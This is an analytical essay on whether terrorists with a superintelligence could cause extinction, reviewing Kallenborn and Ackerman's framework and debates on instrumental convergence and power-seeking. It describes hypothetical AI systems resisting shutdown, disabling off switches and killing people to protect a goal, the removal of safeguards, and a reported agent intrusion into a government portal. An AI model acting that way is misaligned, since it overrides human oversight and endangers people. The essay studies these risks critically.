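# Whether terrorists with a superintelligence could cause human extinction, and how they might acquire one

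## The claim and what it assumes

Existential terrorism is violence by a terrorist group or individual that might cause human extinction or the collapse of global civilisation, whether or not the attackers intend it. The term comes from *Existential Terrorism* (2023), an article by Kallenborn and Ackerman, two American specialists in terrorism and unconventional weapons. The article briefly discusses artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Such a system, if "controlled or inspired by terrorists", could conceivably take over society, extract resources until the Earth became unliveable, or exterminate humanity.

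Kallenborn and Ackerman think that a superintelligence could do existential harm without malice, even if its job were to make paperclips or to find the last digit of pi, a task that would never end because pi has no last digit. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that such a system may need to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats to itself, and that humans are certainly physical resources and possibly threats. This argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as money, computing power and survival.

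The paper argues that the size of this danger depends on how a superintelligence is made, which nobody knew in 2023. Terrorists would find it hard to get one if it takes a massive data centre or extraordinary programming skill, but they might well manage if a laptop and a connection to the cloud are enough. Even if a data centre is needed, a single radicalised computer scientist with the right access could matter a great deal. The paper adds that computer scientists disagree strongly about when superintelligence will come, and whether it will come at all.

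### The framework and its verdict

Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism in two slightly different ways. They first require the terrorist to aim at extinction or global collapse, but a paragraph later they include any action by a non-state actor that might lead to either, intentionally or not. The wider definition is more useful for superintelligence because it also covers a group that asks a superintelligence for something modest and causes extinction by accident. They also drop the requirement, common in definitions of terrorism, that the attacker has a message for an audience, since extinction would leave no one to hear it. They therefore count any violent extremist outside a state as a terrorist.

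The article is fairly pessimistic about the motives of individuals and less so about those of groups. It says that at least a handful of the world's roughly 8 billion people will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. Such a person or group is usually called an omnicidal actor. But one person would currently find this much harder to do than several people acting together, and a group needs a shared ideology. Few ideologies fit. The article names the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, the kind of environmentalism that sees humanity as a disease of the planet, and strong negative utilitarianism, a moral theory that puts reducing suffering first and could recommend ending all human life to achieve it. According to the article, no violent group is known to have explicitly adopted the last of these. A superintelligence that did what its holder wanted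 would make this argument much less reassuring, since a lone omnicidal actor would no longer need collaborators.

The article then sorts the ways of causing existential harm into three pathways.

An *existential attack* is meant to bring about the catastrophe within a relatively short time. The attackers might do this directly, with an engineered pathogen, a superintelligence or self-replicating nanorobots, or indirectly, by tricking nuclear-armed states into a war or turning an asteroid-deflection system against the Earth. An *existential spoiler* is sabotage of people's protection against a danger that the terrorists didn't create. For example, a sympathiser inside NASA might delay the mission to deflect an incoming asteroid, which then kills everyone. *Systemic harm* is a side effect of attacks that weren't meant to cause the catastrophe. Governments may react to an ordinary atrocity by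 restricting research that they will later need, by diverting money and attention to counterterrorism while a larger danger grows, or by overreacting in a way that is itself dangerous.

Superintelligence appears under all of these headings. Terrorists might create or release one as a weapon. They might remove the safeguards from someone else's, which is classed as a spoiler. In the overreaction version of systemic harm, a state decides to use a superintelligence to hunt down a terrorist group and hastily removes the limits on what it can do, making it an existential threat. This last scenario requires a government that already has a superintelligence and panics, but the terrorists need no access to the system and no more skill than an ordinary large attack requires.

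To compare the pathways, Kallenborn and Ackerman use three dimensions:

- **Motivation:** how far the group must want existential harm in particular.
- **Capability:** the money, knowledge and organisation that the attack takes.
- **Contingency:** how far success depends on time, place, politics and other circumstances outside the group's control.

An existential attack requires very high capability. A spoiler attack may take little more than explosives or small arms, but it causes a catastrophe only if a disaster is already close and nobody can repair or reschedule the defence in time. Attackers can cause systemic harm without an existential motive, and the more capable they are, the less luck they need. Even a crude assassination could in principle start a war between great powers, though only in rare circumstances. The paper says that removing the safeguards around a superintelligence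 would take more technical understanding than attacking a summit, but that it isn't obvious such skill would be unusual in many terrorist organisations or even among lone actors. It offers no evidence for this claim, which fits poorly with the expertise it says an existential attack requires.

They conclude overall that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though terrorists could theoretically destroy humanity on purpose. They attach no number to "extremely" and no dates to "near to medium term", and they call the ratings preliminary. Better evidence would be hard to get because a successful attack would leave nobody to study it, so researchers rely on proxies such as failed attempts, the best known being those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Existential harm here includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so extinction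 alone cannot be more likely than existential harm.

The paper puts the immediate risk from superintelligence at zero because nobody has created one. It expects the risk to jump once somebody does and to grow as knowledge of the method spreads, while governments try to reduce it through controls and counterterrorism. It argues that safety standards would help little, since terrorists would probably ignore them. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version for the Irregular Warfare Initiative's military-affairs website, calls an engineered pathogen the only known means of direct existential attack and says that terrorists acquiring a superintelligence is speculative. It allows, though, that the barriers may fall once other people have made the breakthroughs for benign purposes.

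That concession is brief but important. The low estimate rests largely on the expertise and resources required, which the authors think would have to go far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation or even a state-backed one. This is a good reason to doubt that terrorists could invent a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could do harm with one somebody else had invented, because the system would supply the expertise. The full article supports this by listing AI among the technologies that may lower the barriers considerably.

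### Superintelligence, in the strict sense and in Washington's

Kallenborn and Ackerman define superintelligence as an AI that can do every cognitive task a human can do, and do it better. A slightly different definition requires the AI to beat the best humans at practically all such tasks. Both definitions describe only performance, and neither implies anything about the system's goals or whether it has feelings or a will in the human sense.

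No system publicly known in late 2026 meets that description, though some of the people who build AI think one is close. According to VOA, the American international broadcaster, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November 2026 titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people in every field. This is a forecast by an executive whose company develops the technology, and the figure of a thousand isn't based on any measurement. Existing systems already act on computer networks with little supervision, sometimes where their makers don't want them to. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) from the company OpenAI that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in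 June 2026. That intrusion shows some autonomy and some skill, but far less than a system would need to outperform the best humans at nearly everything.

American official documents use the word in another sense. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. That definition, in the U.S. Code, is broad enough to include a programme that recommends films. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, as Business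 Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains.

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. But the order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump has since announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

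This has caused confusion. After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, while Beijing called the same talks an "AI Dialogue". VOA's article uses "SI" for AI in general, then quotes Wang on superintelligence in the strict sense a few paragraphs later. A federal document about terrorists and "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

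### Misaligned with whom?

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its *model weights*. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a thief can steal a model by copying its files. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Filters and monitoring usually run separately from the model, on the developer's computers, so someone who has only the weights can run the model without them. Safeguards that come from training are part of the weights, so every copy includes them, although further training can alter them.

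A *misaligned* system has goals that conflict with what people want, whether those people are humanity as a whole, the particular people who hold the system, or both. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that a terrorist could simply ignore the research on aligning AI with humanity's well-being and develop an unaligned superintelligence without any safeguards. This conflates the two senses of misalignment. A terrorist who ignores that research may well get a system that is indifferent to humanity's well-being, but he has done nothing to align it with his own plans.

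Speaking of a misaligned superintelligence under terrorist control seems contradictory, because a superintelligence that terrorists control does what they want, and a misaligned one presumably does not. The phrase makes sense if we separate three cases.

In the obedient case, the superintelligence does what the terrorists intend, so it is aligned with them but not with humanity. Extinction then depends mainly on whether the terrorists want it or will accept a plan that risks it.

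In the literal case, the superintelligence pursues the goal as the terrorists stated it, without the limits they intended but didn't state. If a group asked it to end a government permanently, it might kill everyone who could ever form another, including the group's own members.

In the **uncontrolled case**, the terrorists build, start or release a superintelligence that pursues its own goals. After that, their wishes make no difference to what it does.

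An aside in Kallenborn and Ackerman's article comes close to the literal case. They imagine somebody who wants to rule the world and releases a superintelligence, believing it shares his ideology. The superintelligence might share it and still let an asteroid destroy the Earth, because preventing that was never part of the ideology.

The pi and paperclip examples also belong outside the obedient case, since nobody who wants paperclips wants to die to get them. If a trivial goal is enough to make a superintelligence lethal, it would be lethal in the hands of an ordinary company too. Terrorists differ because a few of them may want everybody dead, and because the article assumes they would not take precautions. So the stronger the argument from trivial goals, the less of the total danger depends on terrorists in particular.

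### The chain of conditions

For terrorists to cause human extinction by acquiring a superintelligence, five things have to happen. A superintelligence has to exist. Terrorists have to acquire it or a copy of it. It has to pursue their goal, or one of its own, in a way that could kill everyone. Everyone, including anyone else with powerful AI, has to fail to stop it. And everyone has to die, not just a very large number of people.

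Call these conditions S, T, L, N and X. The probability that all of them hold is

P(S) × P(T | S) × P(L | S, T) × P(N | S, T, L) × P(X | S, T, L, N)

where the upright bar means "given that". The numbers below are invented, for some fixed period such as the next thirty years, and serve only to show the arithmetic. They are not estimates.

| Condition | Invented probability, given the conditions above it | Running product |
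|---|---|---|
| S: a superintelligence exists | 50% | 50% |
| T: terrorists acquire it | 5% | 2.5% |
| L: it acts in a way that could kill everyone | 20% | 0.5% |
| N: nobody stops it | 30% | 0.15% |
| X: everyone dies | 10% | 0.015% |

The product is 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700, although no single entry in the table is below 5%. Raising only the chance of acquisition, from 5% to 50%, increases the product tenfold, to about 1 in 670. Even a small product can matter, because with 8 billion people alive, a 0.015% chance of extinction corresponds to an average of 1.2 million deaths. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that governments should consider existential terrorism in their long-term policy even if it is extremely improbable.

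The words "given that" mean that each row has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Anyone judging whether anybody could stop the system has to assume that terrorists already have a superintelligence, and in most worlds where they do, somebody else had one first and may be able to use it in defence. Likewise, a system that has already defeated every attempt to stop it is probably more capable than most, so its chance of killing everyone should be higher than that of a superintelligence picked at random. An analyst who fills in each row with today's world in mind, and then multiplies, can easily get an estimate that is far too low. The probability of condition L is found by multiplying the likelihood of each case (obedient, literal and uncontrolled) by the chance that the system would then do something that could kill everyone, and adding up the results.

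This chain describes an existential attack. In the spoiler and overreaction scenarios, a company or a state holds the superintelligence throughout, so condition T does not apply. Those scenarios depend instead on whether terrorists can get its safeguards removed or frighten a government into removing them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman cover the chain unevenly. Their "zero" for the present comes from S, their doubts about the future mostly concern T, and their pi example is an argument about L. They say little about N and X for superintelligence, relying on the word "conceivably". For pathogens, by contrast, they discuss the natural barriers to a disease that kills everyone and the ability of societies to respond, and for nanorobots they discuss the limits that energy, material and replication speed would set.

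## The argument that a narrow goal could end in extinction

Kallenborn and Ackerman claim that a superintelligence could do existential harm while looking for the last digit of pi. Their claim comes from an older argument that computer scientists and philosophers developed without terrorists in mind. The argument matters most in the literal and uncontrolled cases, where nobody has asked for extinction. It isn't needed if the holders want everybody dead and the system obeys them.

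*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two pathways to extinction by AI. The first is accidents and misuse by malicious people, and the second is AI systems whose goals go against human interests. A case in which a group gives a superintelligence a limited goal and the result kills everyone, including the group, belongs to both.

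### How the argument runs

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, begins with a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, Omohundro argues, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because they serve the robot's goal. It can't play chess if it is turned off, and copies in different places make the loss of any one of them less serious. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro explains that more computing power would improve the robot's play, as would money for chess books and tutors.

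Another text on Self-Aware Systems extends the argument to violence, saying that if somebody persists in trying to stop the robot, it will develop the subgoal of stopping that person permanently. An article in Scientific American gives a simpler example, in which a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere.

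All this assumes a system that pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an AI that can rewrite its own code would look for inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one journey after another and never be better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it maximised *expected utility*. Maximising expected utility means giving each possible outcome a number, multiplying the number by the probability of the outcome, adding up the results for each action, and picking the action with the highest total.

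In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means are useful for many different final goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and resources.

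His best-known example is a system whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. This goal involves no hatred of people, but it doesn't require the system to spare them either. The system gathers matter and energy because it needs both to make paperclips. It stops people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would lead to fewer paperclips. No number of paperclips is ever enough, and better technology lets it turn more of the universe into them.

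Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open whether careful designers could counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would get in the way of their other goals.

Bostrom thinks that a system calculating pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits from destroying them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he sees the outlines of an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating such a machine. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, complains that Bostrom never formulates this argument carefully. A reconstruction needs about six premises:

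1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including one that gives no weight to human life.
2. It chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, with the system still running and its goal unchanged, and with nobody able to interfere.
4. People use resources and consist of them, and some people could switch the system off, change its goal or build a rival.
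5. By the standard of its own goal, the system would gain more from getting rid of people than it would lose.
6. It is able to get rid of all of them.

If all six premises are true, the system kills everyone. Omohundro and Bostrom argue mainly for the third. The fifth is easy to overlook because it sounds like a consequence of the third, but it is a much stronger claim.

The killing doesn't have to be deliberate. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the most important concern is harm as a by-product, for instance because a system consumes resources that people need. Whether the killing is deliberate or accidental affects which goals are dangerous. A system could kill people to remove threats to quite a modest goal, but it would use up what 8 billion people live on only if its goal required an enormous amount of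 resources.

### A territory held for ever

Suppose that a group orders its superintelligence to keep one territory in the group's hands for ever. Under Plan A, the system fortifies the territory and defends it, which works with a probability of 0.95. Under Plan B, it also eliminates everyone who might retake the territory. Over an unlimited future, that means practically everybody outside it. Plan B works with a probability of 0.999. (The numbers are invented.)

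If holding the territory is worth 1, losing it is worth 0 and the system values nothing else, it picks Plan B. It would do so even if Plan B were better by only one chance in a billion. Now let the system assign a disvalue *d* to the killing:

Value of Plan A = 0.95

Value of Plan B = 0.999 − *d*

Plan B is the better choice only if *d* is less than 0.049. A system that regarded the death of almost everyone as even a twentieth as bad as losing the territory would therefore leave people alive. If the disvalue is summed over 8 billion deaths, Plan B is better only if the system values each life at less than about one 163-billionth of the territory. The argument works only if the agent is almost indifferent to human life, at least compared with its goal.

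A superintelligence could choose Plan B for different reasons. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls it *catastrophic underweighting* when a system assigns far too little disvalue to harming humanity, and *rapid swamping* when it values some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs even that harm. A superintelligence could care about people a good deal and still choose Plan B if it had learned to treat the territory as sacred.

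Bostrom argues that an agent that cares only about what happens in one limited region would still have reason to gather resources from far outside it. The agent could use them to build stronger defences and to compute better ways of running the region. It might keep gathering resources indefinitely, because advances in technology would keep making them easier to get.

But the comparison should include more than two plans. Suppose there is also a Plan C, in which the system disarms every possible rival and monitors them forever, with a 0.998 chance of success. If the system objects only to the killing, Plan B now beats Plan C only when *d* is below 0.001. Greater capability therefore makes extermination more feasible, but it also improves the alternatives and leaves less to gain from killing. Only a system with no concern at all for human life would still kill for the smallest gain.

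Extermination also has to be safe for the system. An attempt to kill everyone gives everyone a reason to fight back, including people who never cared about the territory. If their resistance brought Plan B's chance of success below 0.95, even a completely indifferent system would choose Plan A.

Plan B may not lead to extinction either. If "in the group's hands" means that living members must hold the territory, the system has to keep some of them alive. But they would die too if the system interpreted the order differently, perhaps because machines could hold the land in the group's name, or because any living member might one day surrender it. Whether a few thousand people survive could depend on the wording of the order, which the group probably wouldn't choose with this risk in mind.

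### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, is the best-known attempt to give the argument a mathematical basis. In Thorstad's simplified version of the theorem, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. It follows the *optimal policy*, the rule for choosing what to do in each state that brings the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

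A small example shows the main idea. An agent first chooses between shutdown and a junction from which it can reach any of three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and it is patient enough that only the end state matters. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown 75% of the time. With 99 other end states, it would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

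The theorem doesn't assume a particular distribution of rewards. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to shutdown and the three other end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these arrangements, and another state gets it in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any set of rewards, if one choice gives an agent a copy of all the options that another choice gives, at least as many arrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

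They also define *power*, roughly as the average reward an optimal agent could expect from a state onwards, given uncertainty about what the rewards are. If every reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. Shutdown has a power of 0.5. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve things, and it needn't involve power over anybody.

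Turner and colleagues infer from these results that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Their proof doesn't cover this conjecture, and Thorstad notes that they offer little argument for it.

The three-in-four figure is an average over all the goals the system might have had, so it does not apply to a particular terrorist's goal, which is not chosen at random. If the system is ordered to defend a territory forever, shutdown is a bad outcome unless something else can do the defending. If it is ordered to destroy one building and then switch off, shutdown is the best outcome, however many alternatives there are. Anyone who knows the goal should work out which actions best achieve it rather than rely on the average.

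Thorstad calls this problem the *motivational inertness* of shuffled rewards. He gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements of values in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous, because his character and upbringing didn't come from shuffling. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence trained on reasonably good data would likewise not be "lucky" to have decent values.

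The best reply is that counting possible goals makes more sense when people have little idea what goals a system has. This is true in the uncontrolled case, where terrorists have started a system whose goals they neither chose nor checked. Even then, it is a mistake to treat all possible goals as equally likely, because training favours some over others.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem's counting argument can be used to support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which an agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. In the small example, replacing the single shutdown state with nine sheep-counting states would make harmless inactivity optimal in nine cases out of twelve. If the counting argument works, designers could remove the danger by offering their systems a Dreamland. A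 defender can answer that any intelligent agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so they shouldn't count as separate options. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it abandons the method that made shutdown look unlikely, because the conclusion now depends on what the agent cares about rather than on the number of states.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main objection applies to the informal argument as well as to the theorem. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

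- *Goal Realization:* several things would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, so the first claim is true of it. He also pursues it, in that he hopes to receive a monthly salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to most people.

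Gallow makes a similar distinction between what would be useful to have and what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he would rather keep the time it would take. Defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with much less effort. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that the downsides are small without assuming something about the agent's desires. According to the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer those desires from intelligence alone. This is a fair point about downsides in general, but it helps less in the territory example. If we stipulate that the system cares only about the territory, then a downside for it is anything that makes losing the territory more likely.

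Arguments that Goal Pursuit leads to catastrophe usually rely on misalignment. Developers reward a system during training for something close to what they want, and the system learns something slightly different. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He accepts that such errors will happen, but a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned, and it wouldn't kill anyone. The argument requires errors so large that a system would accept the loss of humanity in pursuit of its goal. Thorstad finds no example close to that, and he adds that language models, unlike the key collector, can already explain why a literal reading of an order would be wrong.

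An AI that can explain a limit may still not respect it. Rendall and colleagues say that an AI might recognise what its designers really want and still follow the objective they gave it. The orthogonality thesis also allows for this, since it treats understanding a value and acting on it as separate.

Thorstad also doubts that avoiding shutdown explains why a system would seek to disempower humanity. He thinks it explains why people couldn't simply switch off a system that was already trying to do so. The two questions may be harder to separate in practice. Rendall and colleagues describe a dilemma in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each may then have an incentive to attack first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. A system whose only goal was to keep running could therefore become violent without aiming to rule.

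The most important limit on Thorstad's criticism is that it addresses a prediction about intelligent systems in general. He makes that prediction, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, look unsupported, but a terrorist threat needs only one system with a bad enough combination of goal, values and ability. Thorstad doesn't show, or claim to show, that such a system is impossible. But anyone who argues only that one system might behave this way has to explain why terrorists would end up with it. In a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.

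### What a random superintelligence would do

Gallow tests the default prediction by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. On average across draws, every possible world satisfies Sia equally well, and how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much it likes another. Gallow then asks what Sia would do if it were perfectly rational.

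In a single choice between two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer taking a break from calculating pi to repurpose humanity's atoms as it is to prefer carrying on. With three or more actions, Sia is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An action with a certain outcome scores 1, and a fair coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71. The higher the score, the more widely Sia's possible valuations of the action vary, which makes the action more likely to rank best and also more likely to rank worst. In Gallow's example with three actions, the chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias is modest.

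When choices come in sequence, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later on. He finds none towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence as such. Thorstad reports from Gallow's work that keeping options open may even count against getting rid of people, because their absence would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view of what is likely to happen.

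A defender of Bostrom can object that the single-choice model leaves out what is in dispute. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to act later, but nothing about an action in a one-off choice makes it a case of gathering resources. The results about sequences of choices only partly answer this objection, because the answer depends on which sequence a superintelligence would face. Gallow admits that he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to these sequences.

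Even odds are also not reassuring if one of the two actions is extermination. With more options the guaranteed minimum falls quickly, because Gallow proves only that each of *n* actions has a chance of at least 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which for ten actions is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. A 0.2% chance of extermination would be too low to call extinction the "default", but it would be alarming for a single decision by a real machine. The figure isn't an estimate of that risk, because real developers don't pick a machine's desires at random, and neither would terrorists.

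### Goals with an end, and agents that stop

Making paperclips and calculating digits of pi have no natural end, but many goals do. Gallow gives the example of a Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that conflict with these usual means, such as the goal of using as few resources as possible. Terrorists also have goals that can be completed, such as the release of a prisoner or the death of a particular politician.

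Bostrom replies to this in a footnote about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It can keep checking, using more resources each time. Each check brings less benefit than the last, but the agent will continue forever if no other action has a higher expected value.

This argument works only if the agent gives up nothing it values by checking. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something is wrong with the clips, and each check (with any repair) halves the remaining doubt. If each check means sacrificing something worth even a millionth as much to the agent as its goal, it stops after nine checks. A tiny preference for leaving things alone would prevent the endless search for certainty. The footnote is a good warning about a perfectly single-minded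 agent, but a weak reason to expect the same from a system with any competing preference. A goal that includes "for ever" is harder to limit this way, because a territory that the group holds today may still fall next year.

Agents might also not maximise at all. Thorstad notes this doubt without pursuing it, and Bostrom himself gives a reason for it. Omohundro argues that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money to anyone who exploits them. But Bostrom observes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such people loses little by remaining somewhat inconsistent, and saves the effort of making its preferences consistent.

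In the territory example, a system that accepted any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success could settle for Plan A and stop looking. That would be an improvement, but Plan B passes the same test, and the system would have no reason to reject it if it came up first. Safety would have to come from something that counts against killing, as *d* does.

Other sceptics deny that a narrow goal could lead an AI to act outside that goal's field. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess computer's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its programmers defined. More computing power would let it search more positions, but it couldn't decide to steal a computer, because stealing isn't a move in chess. This is right about ordinary chess software, but it doesn't apply to a system that plans and acts in the wider world, which is the only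 kind that would be useful to a group that wanted to hold a territory.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, questions whether a system could become powerful enough. Bostrom's book describes the speed at which intelligence grows as

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

where *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is how strongly it resists improvement. If *O* rises in proportion to intelligence and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if resistance rises in the same way, because the easy improvements come first, growth settles down to a steady rate and there is no explosion. Benthall argues that prediction, which intelligent action depends on, is hard to improve by self-modification alone. A system can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or run faster than its hardware allows, and for better data it has to go out into the world.

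This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would arise suddenly by rewriting itself. It matters much less once terrorists acquire a finished one, because someone else has already solved the problem. But if progress is slow, other people are more likely to have systems of similar strength, which would make killing everyone harder.

### What a terrorist holder would change

Terrorists would most affect *d*, the weight that the system gives to human life. A developer who wants customers has strong reason to make *d* large, but a group planning to use the system for violence has reason to make it smaller, if only so that the system will carry out ordinary attacks. If the system were trained to treat the deaths of the group's enemies as good, *d* could become negative. With a *d* of −0.1, the system would prefer Plan B to Plan A even if Plan B had only an 86% chance of success. Most groups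 would want the system to spare their own people, which would be an obstacle to extinction if the system complied.

Terrorists might also give a superintelligence more extreme goals than a company would. A company usually wants a product by a certain date and within a budget. A movement that promises its followers eternal rule, or that its enemies can never return, needs certainty over an unlimited future, and that is the most dangerous kind of request to make of a single-minded system. Not every group has such aims, and one that wanted a ransom could state a goal with a clear end.

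People would also be a much more serious threat to the system. Hardly anyone would try to destroy a machine that makes paperclips, at least until it misbehaved, but governments would have good reason to attack a superintelligence in terrorist hands as soon as they discovered it. If their opposition cut Plan A's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.6 and left Plan B's unchanged, Plan B would be the better choice for any *d* below 0.399, so the system could choose it without being almost indifferent to human life. Assuming that Plan B's chance stays the same is generous to Plan B, since governments would try to stop it too.

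Terror ists having control of a superintelligence would not change whether intelligence can be combined with any goal, or whether resources are useful. It also would not make a system maximise if it didn't already, unless the group retrained it. A system held by terrorists would probably have more difficulty gaining the ability to remove everyone than one held by a leading developer or a state, because a terrorist group would usually have fewer computers and might face other superintelligences. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusions concern a system without significant rivals. He concedes that a latecomer may find the available resources already taken, and that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

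## Whether terrorists could control what they acquired

A group could acquire a superintelligence without being able to make it do what they want. The danger to everyone else depends on whether the system obeys the group, takes its orders literally, or pursues its own goals. It can also depend on whether the group wants to kill everyone or wants something more limited, such as territory or the fall of a government.

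| | Omnicidal holder | Holder with limited aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedient** | A deliberate attempt at extinction, planned by the superintelligence | The group gets what it wants; extinction only if it accepts a plan that risks it |
| **Literal** | Usually the same attempt, though a badly worded order might spare people | Possible extinction by accident, including the group |
| **Uncontrolled** | Whatever the system's own goals lead to | Exactly the same |

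The holders' motives matter most in the first row and not at all in the last. How useful it is to know what terrorists want therefore depends partly on how well anyone can control such a system.

### If the system obeys

Once someone who wants to kill everyone has ordered an obedient superintelligence to do it, human survival depends on what the system can do and whether anyone can stop it.

A group with limited aims would mainly endanger its enemies. In *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a forum discussion, one contributor suggests that the outcome might not be too bad if terrorists controlled a very capable AI, because most of them want political change and could stop being violent once they had it. The contributor is more afraid of people who value hurting others for its own sake. This view understates the danger from political groups, since some want to kill a whole people, and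 the enemies of a group that was about to win might fight back with nuclear weapons. Still, most groups would probably reject a plan that killed their own supporters, and an obedient superintelligence could identify such plans for them. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would use the same information to choose a plan.

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, worries that solving it could end in disaster. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, his post on the forum LessWrong, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He expects the first such systems to take orders, because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values, and because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's.

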